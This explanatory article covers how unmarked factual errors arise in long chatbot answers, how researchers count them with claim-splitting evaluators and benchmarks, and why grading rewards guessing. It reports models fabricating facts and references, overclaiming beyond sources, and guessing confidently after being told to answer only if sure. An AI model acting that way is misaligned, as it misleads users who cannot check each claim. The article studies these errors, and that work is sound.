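# Unmarked factual errors in long AI answers and the work of checking them

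## What a long answer contains and what a warning would be

Many people now look things up using chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which run on text-generating programs called large language models. A typical reply runs to several paragraphs in an even, confident tone, and some of its statements may be false. Usually nothing on the screen shows which statements are false, so a reader who wants to know has to check independently.

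In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise an academic paper he had written with a colleague, Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*). The paper, *Rhyme and reason*, interprets five poems about environmental change that came out of workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees. It uses interpretive phenomenology, a method for exploring how people experience some part of their lives. Illingworth and Jack did not test anyone's memory, and they state that they were not trying to demonstrate a change in behaviour. The summary also gave the paper's publication year as 2019 instead of 2018.

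Illingworth caught the mistake only because the paper was his. The summary was well written, and a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel as if someone has checked it. He writes that if the paper had been another researcher's, he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone. His post doesn't reproduce the summary, so readers can't tell how much of the rest was accurate. He also reports that newer models serve him better. Invented references have almost stopped appearing in his own use, but he now sees overclaiming, where a summary of a real source goes further than the source does, for example by turning a correlation into a cause.

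### Claims, errors and hallucinations

People who study such mistakes usually split an answer into claims. A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself, also called an atomic claim or atomic fact in the research literature. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". This sentence combines her nationality, profession and date of birth, and a model's confidence could be high for the year but low for the day. A long answer, meaning one of several sentences or more, can easily contain dozens of claims. An unmarked error is a false claim that neither the answer nor the interface marks as doubtful. Illingworth's summary had at least two, the finding about memory and the year.

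Deciding where one claim ends and the next begins takes some judgement. The incorrect sentence in the summary claims both that poetry boosts memory by 27% and that this paper proved it. Anyone with the paper can establish that the second claim is false. The paper offers no evidence for or against the first.

In general use, a hallucination is a plausible claim that is false or has no support, but researchers define the word in several incompatible ways. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on automatic summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document does not support, even if it is true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the document, from extrinsic ones, which the document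 neither confirms nor rules out. Under that scheme, "poetry boosts memory by 27%" is extrinsic and "this paper proved it" is intrinsic. Later writers widened the term to cover fluent but false statements, whether or not there is a document to compare them to. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* uses the term even more loosely, to include wrong dates and definitions, fabricated quotes and references, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions, which may not contain a false claim.

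The same reply can count as a hallucination under one of these definitions but not under another. Suppose a user supplies a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives, and the AI replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher in factual question answering might not.

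Their remedy is to make every study state its assumptions: what counts as the truth (they call this the reference world model), what part of it the model can see, and which source wins when two conflict. With those fixed, each claim *c* in an answer *y* comes out as true, false or unknown, and

*y* hallucinates if and only if at least one claim *c* in *y* is false.

In one of their examples, an invented firm called TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, which is less than analysts expected. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but says that the firm beat expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. Two of the three claims are false, so the summary counts as a hallucination. This definition is clear but coarse for long answers, because it puts a forty-claim answer with one error in the same class as an answer that is entirely invented. A reader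 who has to use the answer needs a verdict on each claim.

A claim is grounded when an existing source supports it. An invented reference fails this test because the source does not exist, and the 27% claim fails because its source, though real, does not support it. A grounded claim can still be false if its source is mistaken, and many true claims in chatbot answers have no source attached.

### How the text comes about

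A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next, given all the text so far, including the user's question and any document the user has supplied. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that in training, too, the model must always guess the next word.

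This loop doesn't have to include a step that compares a finished claim with a source. "27%" can appear after "boosts memory by" just because a number like that is a likely continuation. If the source is part of the input, its words change the probabilities, and the result is often an accurate summary, but that isn't the same as checking the summary against the source. Many developers add searches and second passes around the loop, but generation works without them.

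The phrase "predicting the next word" understates what happens inside a language model. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, settled on possible rhyme words before starting the second line. They also found a mechanism somewhat like a check. By default, a pathway in the model leads it to decline a question for lack of information, but a signal for familiar names suppresses that pathway. The model declined to answer a question about an unknown "Michael Batkin", but when the researchers artificially switched on the signal, it answered that he plays chess. The signal can also wrongly suppress the pathway without intervention, when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. The mechanism therefore registers whether a name is familiar, not whether a given claim about the person is true. Anthropic cautions that its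 method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Why length changes the problem

Suppose the question is what year Amelia Earhart was born and the answer is "1897". The answer makes one claim, which a reader can accept or reject. A system can do the same by computing a confidence score, a number meant to say how likely a claim is to be correct, and showing the answer only if the score passes some threshold. Goren and colleagues note that this approach, called selective generation, suits short replies because it is reasonable to treat the whole reply as a single decision.

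The scores are useful to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the claims given a score of 80% are true. Calibration describes a large batch of claims, so even with perfect calibration, a reader can't tell from a score of 80% whether a particular claim is true.

If only the birthday is doubtful in a biography of several dozen sentences, withholding the biography discards everything that was right in it, and showing it passes on the error. Cutting the sentence with the birthday is better, but may also remove the nationality and the profession. Goren and colleagues recall the public debut of Bard, Google's chatbot, in February 2023. A demonstration answer said the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first had been taken nearly two decades earlier. The telescope has taken pictures of such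 planets, so only the words "very first" were false. Liu and colleagues give an example of a sentence that begins with the false part. It says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse, and then correctly describes the themes of Murakami's novels. A reader who knows the novels may well find the whole sentence more believable because of that description.

The risk of an error grows quickly with the number of claims in an answer. If each claim has a calibrated score of 95%, a one-claim answer is right 95 times in 100. An answer with twenty such claims contains one false claim on average, and if errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. (The 95% is illustrative, and the next section gives measured rates. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model may build on an earlier mistake.) A reader could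 correctly judge such an answer to be mostly right without knowing which sentence to avoid repeating.

Spot checks help less as the text grows. If one of an answer's twenty claims is false, a reader who checks five at random has a one in four chance of finding it. With one false claim among a hundred, the chance falls to one in twenty. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which unsupported claims become diluted among supported ones as the text gets longer and the capacity for checking stays fixed. Five claims that check out are some evidence about the rest, but they don't prove that the rest are correct.

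The verification burden is the time, skill and money a reader needs to find out which claims are true. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) breaks down this work for a scientific paper. A reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence offered for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the choice of methods, and keep track of the limitations. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and time as well, and in Ma's account that effort served as a rough filter on what got written. AI has removed much of the effort of writing without making checking easier to anything like the same degree. Ma adds that the burden falls on every reader, because each must reconstruct the argument again.

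Ma is writing about science, where a referee may have reviewed the text before others read it. A chatbot answer is usually written for one person, who is the first to read it. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes. At that rate, checking an answer with twenty claims would take forty minutes, assuming the sources exist and the reader can understand them. Illingworth himself had almost no checking to do because he already knew what the paper contained.

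In research on how people use AI, "over-reliance" is the standard term for accepting a wrong answer without checking it. Readers tend to over-rely on only part of a long answer. Someone who had quoted the 27% in a lecture would have over-relied on that claim, even if the rest of the summary was sound.

### Four things a warning could be

A warning is any signal that a particular claim or answer may be wrong. People also use the word for the general notices that chatbot companies post about their products, and designers have tried several other forms. These forms differ mainly in how precisely they identify what might be wrong. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, applied to Illingworth's summary.

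| Warning | What he might have seen | Where it places the doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge in the text | "The paper may have found an effect on memory" | In one sentence, for a reader who notices the "may" |
| Mark on one claim | A coloured highlight over "boosts memory by 27%" | On that claim |
| Score for the whole answer | "Confidence: 60%" below the summary | Somewhere in the summary |
| General disclaimer | A standing line that the chatbot can make mistakes | Nowhere in particular |

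A hedge changes a claim, and Liu and colleagues insist that anyone who splits an answer into claims must treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different. The hedged version is also harder to prove wrong, because "likely" is not strictly wrong even if X turns out false. Liu and colleagues would assess such a statement only if it included a number, as in "70% likely". Developers do want models to hedge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* cites the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which states that indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be incorrect. But a model generates hedges through the same token-by-token process as the rest of the answer. It can put "probably" before a well-established fact and state a guess without a hedge, so a reader cannot safely assume that the unhedged sentences are the reliable ones.

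Marking individual claims is more complicated, because software has to split the answer into claims, score each one and mark those that fall below a threshold. Goren and colleagues do the first two steps by prompting the model to list its own claims and rate its confidence in them. They then replace the doubtful claims with vaguer ones, though the same ratings could be used to choose which claims to highlight. A higher threshold marks more of the errors but also produces more false alarms, which are warnings on true claims. A mark locates the doubt better than anything else in the table, but it doesn't explain what is wrong. For example, a stranger would not have learned from a highlight over "27%" that the study never measured memory.

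A score for the whole answer works well when the answer makes one claim, but on a long answer even the score's meaning is unclear. A score of 85% below an answer with twenty claims could mean that 85% of the claims are accurate, so three are false, or that there is an 85% chance that the answer contains no errors. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and heard both interpretations. Some interviewees thought the percentage was the part of the answer that came from the cited source, and several switched between interpretations within one interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but they do show that the score needs an explanation. Under all of these interpretations, the score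 also doesn't identify which sentences might be wrong.

The general disclaimer is the easiest of the four to provide. Anthropic's support page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* is typical. It warns that Claude can write things that look correct but are very mistaken, and it tells users to carefully scrutinise high-stakes advice. This is accurate, and a newcomer may need to hear it, but it is the same for every answer, so it cannot help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one or find the bad sentences within an answer. By the definition above, an error in an answer that carries only a general disclaimer is still unmarked.

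## How errors in long answers are counted and how common they are

Since 2023, most researchers who count errors in long answers have used versions of the same procedure. They list the claims, look for evidence on each, and report the share that the evidence supports. Their published error rates range from about 1% of claims to more than 90%. Some models are more accurate than others, but much of that range comes from which questions the researchers choose and what they accept as evidence.

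### From an answer to a percentage

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel. Her second, for chemistry, came in 1912 and made her an inspiration to every young scientist." The chemistry prize came in 1911, not 1912.

A language model first splits the answer into claims, usually by following a few worked examples. The software then rewrites any claim that doesn't make sense by itself. For example, "Her second came in 1912" would be useless as a search query, so the software adds her name and the name of the prize. It then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence, and a language model checks whether the results support each claim. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

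| Claim after splitting and rewriting | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Supported |
| Marie Curie won her Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912 | Contradicted |
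| Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize made her an inspiration to every young scientist | Opinion |

No search could settle the last claim. An evaluator that leaves it out scores the answer at 83% (five of six claims supported), while one that counts it as unsupported scores it at 71% (five of seven). If the splitter had also listed "Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband", the 83% score would rise to 86%, although the answer would be no more accurate.

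*VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that one popular evaluator finds 23 claims in an average answer of 14 sentences. Checking the answer takes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 web searches and 23 more model calls to judge the results, for a total of about 100 seconds.

A claim labeled "unsupported" is not necessarily false. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), people compared 320 claims from model answers with search results for each claim. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted fewer than 3%. For nearly all the others, the results were inconclusive, sometimes because the claim was too vague to look up. Because contradictions were so rare, *VERISCORE* combined the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. An error rate that counts all unsupported claims as errors therefore includes true claims that the search failed to confirm.

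### How the measures developed

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the procedure its standard form. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to split the answers and check the claims against Wikipedia. For an answer *y* and a knowledge source *C*,

*f(y)* = (claims in *y* that *C* supports) / (claims in *y*),

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the questions it answers. Refusals don't count against it. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, an older OpenAI model called InstructGPT scored 42.5%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%. These are figures for 2023 systems, and current models make far fewer errors on such questions.

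ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims in eight sentences, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. This mixing was the main argument for counting claims instead of sentences. But the formula gives every claim the same weight, so an invented prison term lowers a biography's score by the same amount as a wrong middle name.

Wikipedia isn't a complete record either. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, ten were something other than plain factual errors, such as subjective remarks or annotators' mistakes. The automated version of FActScore is further limited because it checks claims only against the person's Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of *The Devil's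 Advocate*. The claim counted as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention the director. On 786 claims that annotators had checked with the whole internet available, the automated FActScore matched their judgments only 70% of the time.

LongFact and its evaluator SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies and Wikipedia. LongFact contains 2,280 questions on 38 topics. According to *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), Wei's team prompted GPT-4 to write questions about particular objects and concepts that need several paragraphs to answer. SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards any it classifies as irrelevant, and checks each remaining claim with up to five Google searches. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with their annotators on 84% of claims, but took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents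 per answer. Their own evaluator, BAFE, reached 89% by checking Wikipedia first and running one Google search on any claim Wikipedia didn't support.

SAFE also came with a new score. Under FActScore, a model could get 100% by stating one safe fact and stopping. The new score, F1@K, adds a recall term that rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims. If *S* is the number of supported claims, *N* the number of all claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage, then

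precision *P* = *S/N*,

recall *R* = min(*S/K*, 1),

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0.

With *K* = 10, the Curie answer without its opinion has five supported claims out of six, so *P* is 0.83, *R* is 0.5 and the score is 0.63. Its first sentence alone would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, and would score 0.33, which is the ordering the formula's designers wanted. But an answer with twenty claims, eight of them unsupported, has a precision of 0.6 and full recall, so it scores 0.75, higher than the Curie answer despite having eight times as many unsupported claims. F1@K suits a developer who wants an informative model, but precision and the number of claims are more useful to a reader worried about unmarked errors.

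Song and her co-authors designed VeriScore for answers that mix facts with advice, opinion and examples. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and it reads neighbouring sentences while extracting, so it needs no separate rewriting step. SAFE had extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as claims, and had split a sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Trivial claims like these are nearly always true, so they raise the score. Annotators comparing the two lists of claims preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore sets *K* separately for each type of question, at the median number of claims in the models' answers.

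The opposite failure is to lose part of a claim's meaning when splitting an answer into claims. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer saying that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the price drop but left out the condition. In a sample of 451 claims that SAFE had extracted, annotators judged about 13% incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. SAFE also missed about one relation per answer, such as one event causing another. VeriFact uses three language models to find such gaps and then repairs them. When people repaired incomplete claims by hand, a quarter of the verdicts changed, and many claims went from supported to contradicted, so careless splitting can make a model look more accurate than it is.

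The VeriFact team also objected to using one *K* for a whole set of questions, since some questions need two facts and others fifty. Their benchmark, FactRBench, gives each question its own list of reference facts, taken from well-rated Reddit answers or from claims by four leading models that passed a check. One question asks why English is not the official language of the United States. A model replied, correctly, that the country had no official language at the federal level, without giving a reason. It got 100% for precision and 34% for recall. (A 2025 executive order has since made English the official language, so the same reply would now be wrong.)

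FACTORY (2025) introduced a new set of challenging prompts, selected and checked by people. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that even the most capable models of the time made many unsupported claims in response to them. The basic procedure for checking answers has stayed the same. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes the evaluators it compares as variations on splitting answers into claims, searching for evidence and judging the claims. One of them, FaStFact, reduces the number of searches by first screening claims according to the model's confidence.

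### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test meant to stay difficult for models that can search the web. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an existing verified set. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. The medical questions draw on guidelines such as those of NICE, the English health guidance body.

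Each question opens a conversation. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so the model under test gives three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim, so that the judge has something definite to check. The judge searches in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs instead of relying on search snippets, and picks out the most relevant passages. It then decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One example is the claim that a test called SimpleQA gathers questions on "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but it specifies that the answers should not change over time.

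Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge reads the whole answer and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the other three subjects and judged up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. The table gives the resulting hallucination rates in per cent for some of the models. "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they answer.

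| Subject | GPT-5 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 46.9 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 87.3 | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 83.8 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 41.2 | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 64.8 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

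The averages mix two units, because errors are counted per answer in programming and per claim in the other three subjects. Without programming, Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate falls from about 71% without web search to 31% with it. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions, and so did Opus 4.5 on programming. These were among the strongest models available when Fan and colleagues ran the test, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

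For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often claims failed each of the two tests. Without search, 38.6% of the claims by Opus 4.5 cited a source that the judge rejected as non-existent or wrong. Subtracting that from the 84.0% total leaves about 45% that cited a genuine source that did not support them. With search, these shares fell to 7.0% and about 23%.

Search cut GPT-5.2 thinking's bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of its claims citing a real source that didn't support them barely changed, from about 47% to 46%. These errors are harder to notice than invented references because the links work. Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude is partly due to their choice of sources. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from a search result, while Claude cited more encyclopaedic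 pages.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking about 120 claims, and the judge agreed with them on 97% of the references but only 88% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim. SAFE agreed with them on 82% of the same decisions. Disagreement of that size can't account for an error rate of 60%, but it would matter much more for a rate of 1%, because wrongly rejecting even one true claim in a hundred would double the rate. An average can still be about right if the wrongly accepted claims balance the wrongly rejected ones. Min and colleagues found that their automated scores were within 2 percentage points of human scores.

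### Why the same models score 1% and 65%

Fan and colleagues mention that GPT-5 models without web access can have a hallucination rate as low as about 1% on LongFact. In their own test, GPT-5 thinking without web access had a rate of 64.8%.

This is partly because the questions differ. LongFact's questions are about well-known subjects, most of which have extensive coverage on the web. HalluHard's questions tend to be about niche details, and its follow-up questions often build on the model's previous answer.

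HalluHard's standard of proof is also stricter than SAFE's. SAFE accepts a claim if any of its search results supports it, wherever the model learned it. HalluHard requires support from the source the model named, so a model without web access has to recall the source from memory as well as the fact. A true claim with a wrong reference counts as a hallucination, so the 64.8% figure doesn't measure the share of false statements. Some of the claims it counts would rightly pass a SAFE check, but others would pass wrongly, because a search snippet can seem to confirm a claim that the full text contradicts.

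Because the questions and the standard both change, the two figures can't show how much each contributes to the gap. Neither set of questions is a sample of what people ask chatbots. Someone who asks for an overview of photosynthesis can expect an error rate closer to LongFact's. HalluHard is a better guide for a lawyer who asks for obscure case law with citations, and there the models with web search still failed on a third of legal claims.

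### What developers report

Developers publish their own error rates, usually in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reports that 0.8% of claims by the thinking version were incorrect, and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures were 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 thinking. An AI grader with web access checked responses to prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine's account is second-hand and doesn't define a major error, but it shows that error rates for the same model can differ widely depending on whether claims or responses are counted.

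The figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement. The hallucination rate was first given as 4.2%, fell to 2% when OpenAI republished the page that afternoon, and was back at 4.2% by the next day. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and the run. If so, the noise is about as large as the whole Astra figure but small compared with the gap between Astra and Sol, which stayed at seven or eight points. The claim that Astra improved on Sol is therefore better supported than either model's exact rate.

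Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate the margin of error. The announcement says its scores are the best a model achieved at any effort setting, so ordinary users may see worse results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and so differ from those OpenAI published at launch. A chart built from several years of system cards could therefore show changes unrelated to how often the models are wrong.

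### From wrong claims to wrong answers

For *n* independent claims, each with a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An answer with 30 claims, about as many as in the 2023 biographies, has a 26% chance of containing at least one error if the error rate is 1% per claim, and a 60% chance if it is 3%. It also matters whether a developer has published the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers that contain an error. If Astra's 4.2% is a share of claims, a 30-claim answer has a 72% chance of containing an error, but if it is a share of answers, the chance for a typical answer is 4.2%. Some studies report only the share of answers with a problem, as the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC did for questions about the news.

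GPT-5.2 got 0.8% of claims wrong, and 5.8% of its answers contained an error. These figures are roughly what independent errors would produce if answers had about seven claims each, and answers to everyday prompts may well be that short. If the answers were longer, then either errors tended to occur together or many of them were too minor to be counted in the 5.8%.

When errors cluster, the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer answers. If 1,000 answers contain 30 claims each and 1% of the claims are wrong, there are 300 errors. If the errors are independent, about 260 answers contain at least one. If the model instead makes no mistakes on nine topics out of ten and gets 10% of claims wrong on the tenth, there are still 300 errors on average, but only about 96 answers contain any, averaging about three each.

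Errors seem to cluster by topic. ChatGPT's FActScore in 2023 was about 80% for the people its training data mentioned most and 16% for the rarest. To look for clustering within answers, Zhao and colleagues marked each claim in a biography as correct or incorrect and calculated how well an error predicted another one nearby. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. Their calculation subtracts each answer's average, so it can't detect when some answers are much worse than others.

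Finding one error is a good reason to suspect the rest of that answer, mainly because it suggests that the model is unreliable on that subject. A published average error rate is least useful to someone asking about an obscure subject, since most of the answers used to calculate it may concern subjects on which the model is more reliable.

### Whether longer answers are less accurate

Longer answers contain more claims and so more errors, and each claim may also be less likely to be right. Min and colleagues noticed that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. They suggested that writers tend to put common facts such as nationality first, and that an early mistake might lead to later ones.

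Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 100 to 500 words, changing only the requested length. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

To find out whether early mistakes cause later ones, researchers replaced the facts in the first sentence of each biography with false ones and had the model continue. One altered sentence gave Harrison Ford's birth date as 14 July 1943 instead of 13 July 1942. The share of supported claims in the second sentence barely fell, from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across everything after the first sentence, it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. A wrong date is a mild test because little else in a biography depends on it. A wrong profession might cause more later errors.

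They then tested whether the amount of preceding text was the cause. The model wrote a section of varying length on the person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section stayed at about 92.5% however much text came before it.

The remaining possible explanation is that the model runs out of facts it has learned well, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion. They compared 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, with 400 words divided between two. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally, and the divided version was more accurate by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. In one case, a 100-word biography of an Indian judge gave the correct dates for his time as chief justice, while the 200-word version added that he reached the post in 2009, a year too early. The experiments fit facts exhaustion better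 than the other two explanations, but the researchers could not observe which facts the model had learned, and they worked mainly with one model on encyclopaedic subjects.

Errors may follow a different pattern in conversations. In three of HalluHard's four subjects, hallucination rates rose from one answer to the next, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own mistakes. This need not contradict the biography experiment, because asking a model for another citation can prompt it to reuse an earlier one. The follow-up questions may also ask for details on which the model is less reliable, which would be facts exhaustion again. In programming, the fourth subject, the rate fell over the conversation, and the questions tended to narrow to fixing one function.

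Longer answers contain more errors mainly because they make more claims, and only secondarily because a larger share of those claims is wrong. Going from 100 to 500 words raised GPT-4o's error rate from 5.5% to 9.5%, less than double. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words, the longer biography would contain five times as many claims and between eight and nine times as many errors. Asking for a shorter answer therefore avoids errors mostly by reducing the number of claims, and a little by leaving out the ones the model was least likely to get right.

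## Why models state doubtful claims in the same tone as sure ones

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Any of these answers would have looked fine by itself, and only asking repeatedly showed that the model was guessing.

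The example comes from the paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. Kalai and his co-authors first explain why a model guesses at all, and then why so many guesses remain after later training.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. The paper proves that a model that imitates well will still invent birthdays, even if the text it learned from contains no mistakes. The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half false. Any language model can do the sorting by accepting the statements to which it assigns a probability above some cutoff. If *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones, then

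error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The last two terms are small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and because pretraining tends to remove the form of miscalibration that *δ* measures. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones sorts about half of them wrongly, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

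A pretrained model's expected error rate on facts without a pattern is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. References to books and articles fit this rule less well. Most titles appear many times because authors publicise their work, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and his co-authors reply that their result is only a lower bound, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

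OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer instead of stating a guess. For example, a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know".

### How scoring rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be helpful and accurate, and compare versions using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess scores, on average, its probability of being right. Even a birthday picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

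Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score of a guess is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t*, an examiner should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the expected score for guessing at different levels of confidence. Declining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point (threshold 50%) | 3 points (threshold 75%) | 9 points (threshold 90%) |
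| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and his co-authors found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They want these existing tests to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in each question. They argue that adding more hallucination tests would not be enough while the scores that developers advertise still reward guessing.

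Vempala, one of the co-authors, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The journal version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2%, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but with a one-point penalty for errors it would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

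The main experiment, run in February 2026, used a simple method to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, then checks whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it declines to answer. The next table gives average scores for questions that don't mention how answers will be graded.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary answer | Accuracy, with the check | One-point penalty, ordinary answer | One-point penalty, with the check |
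| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
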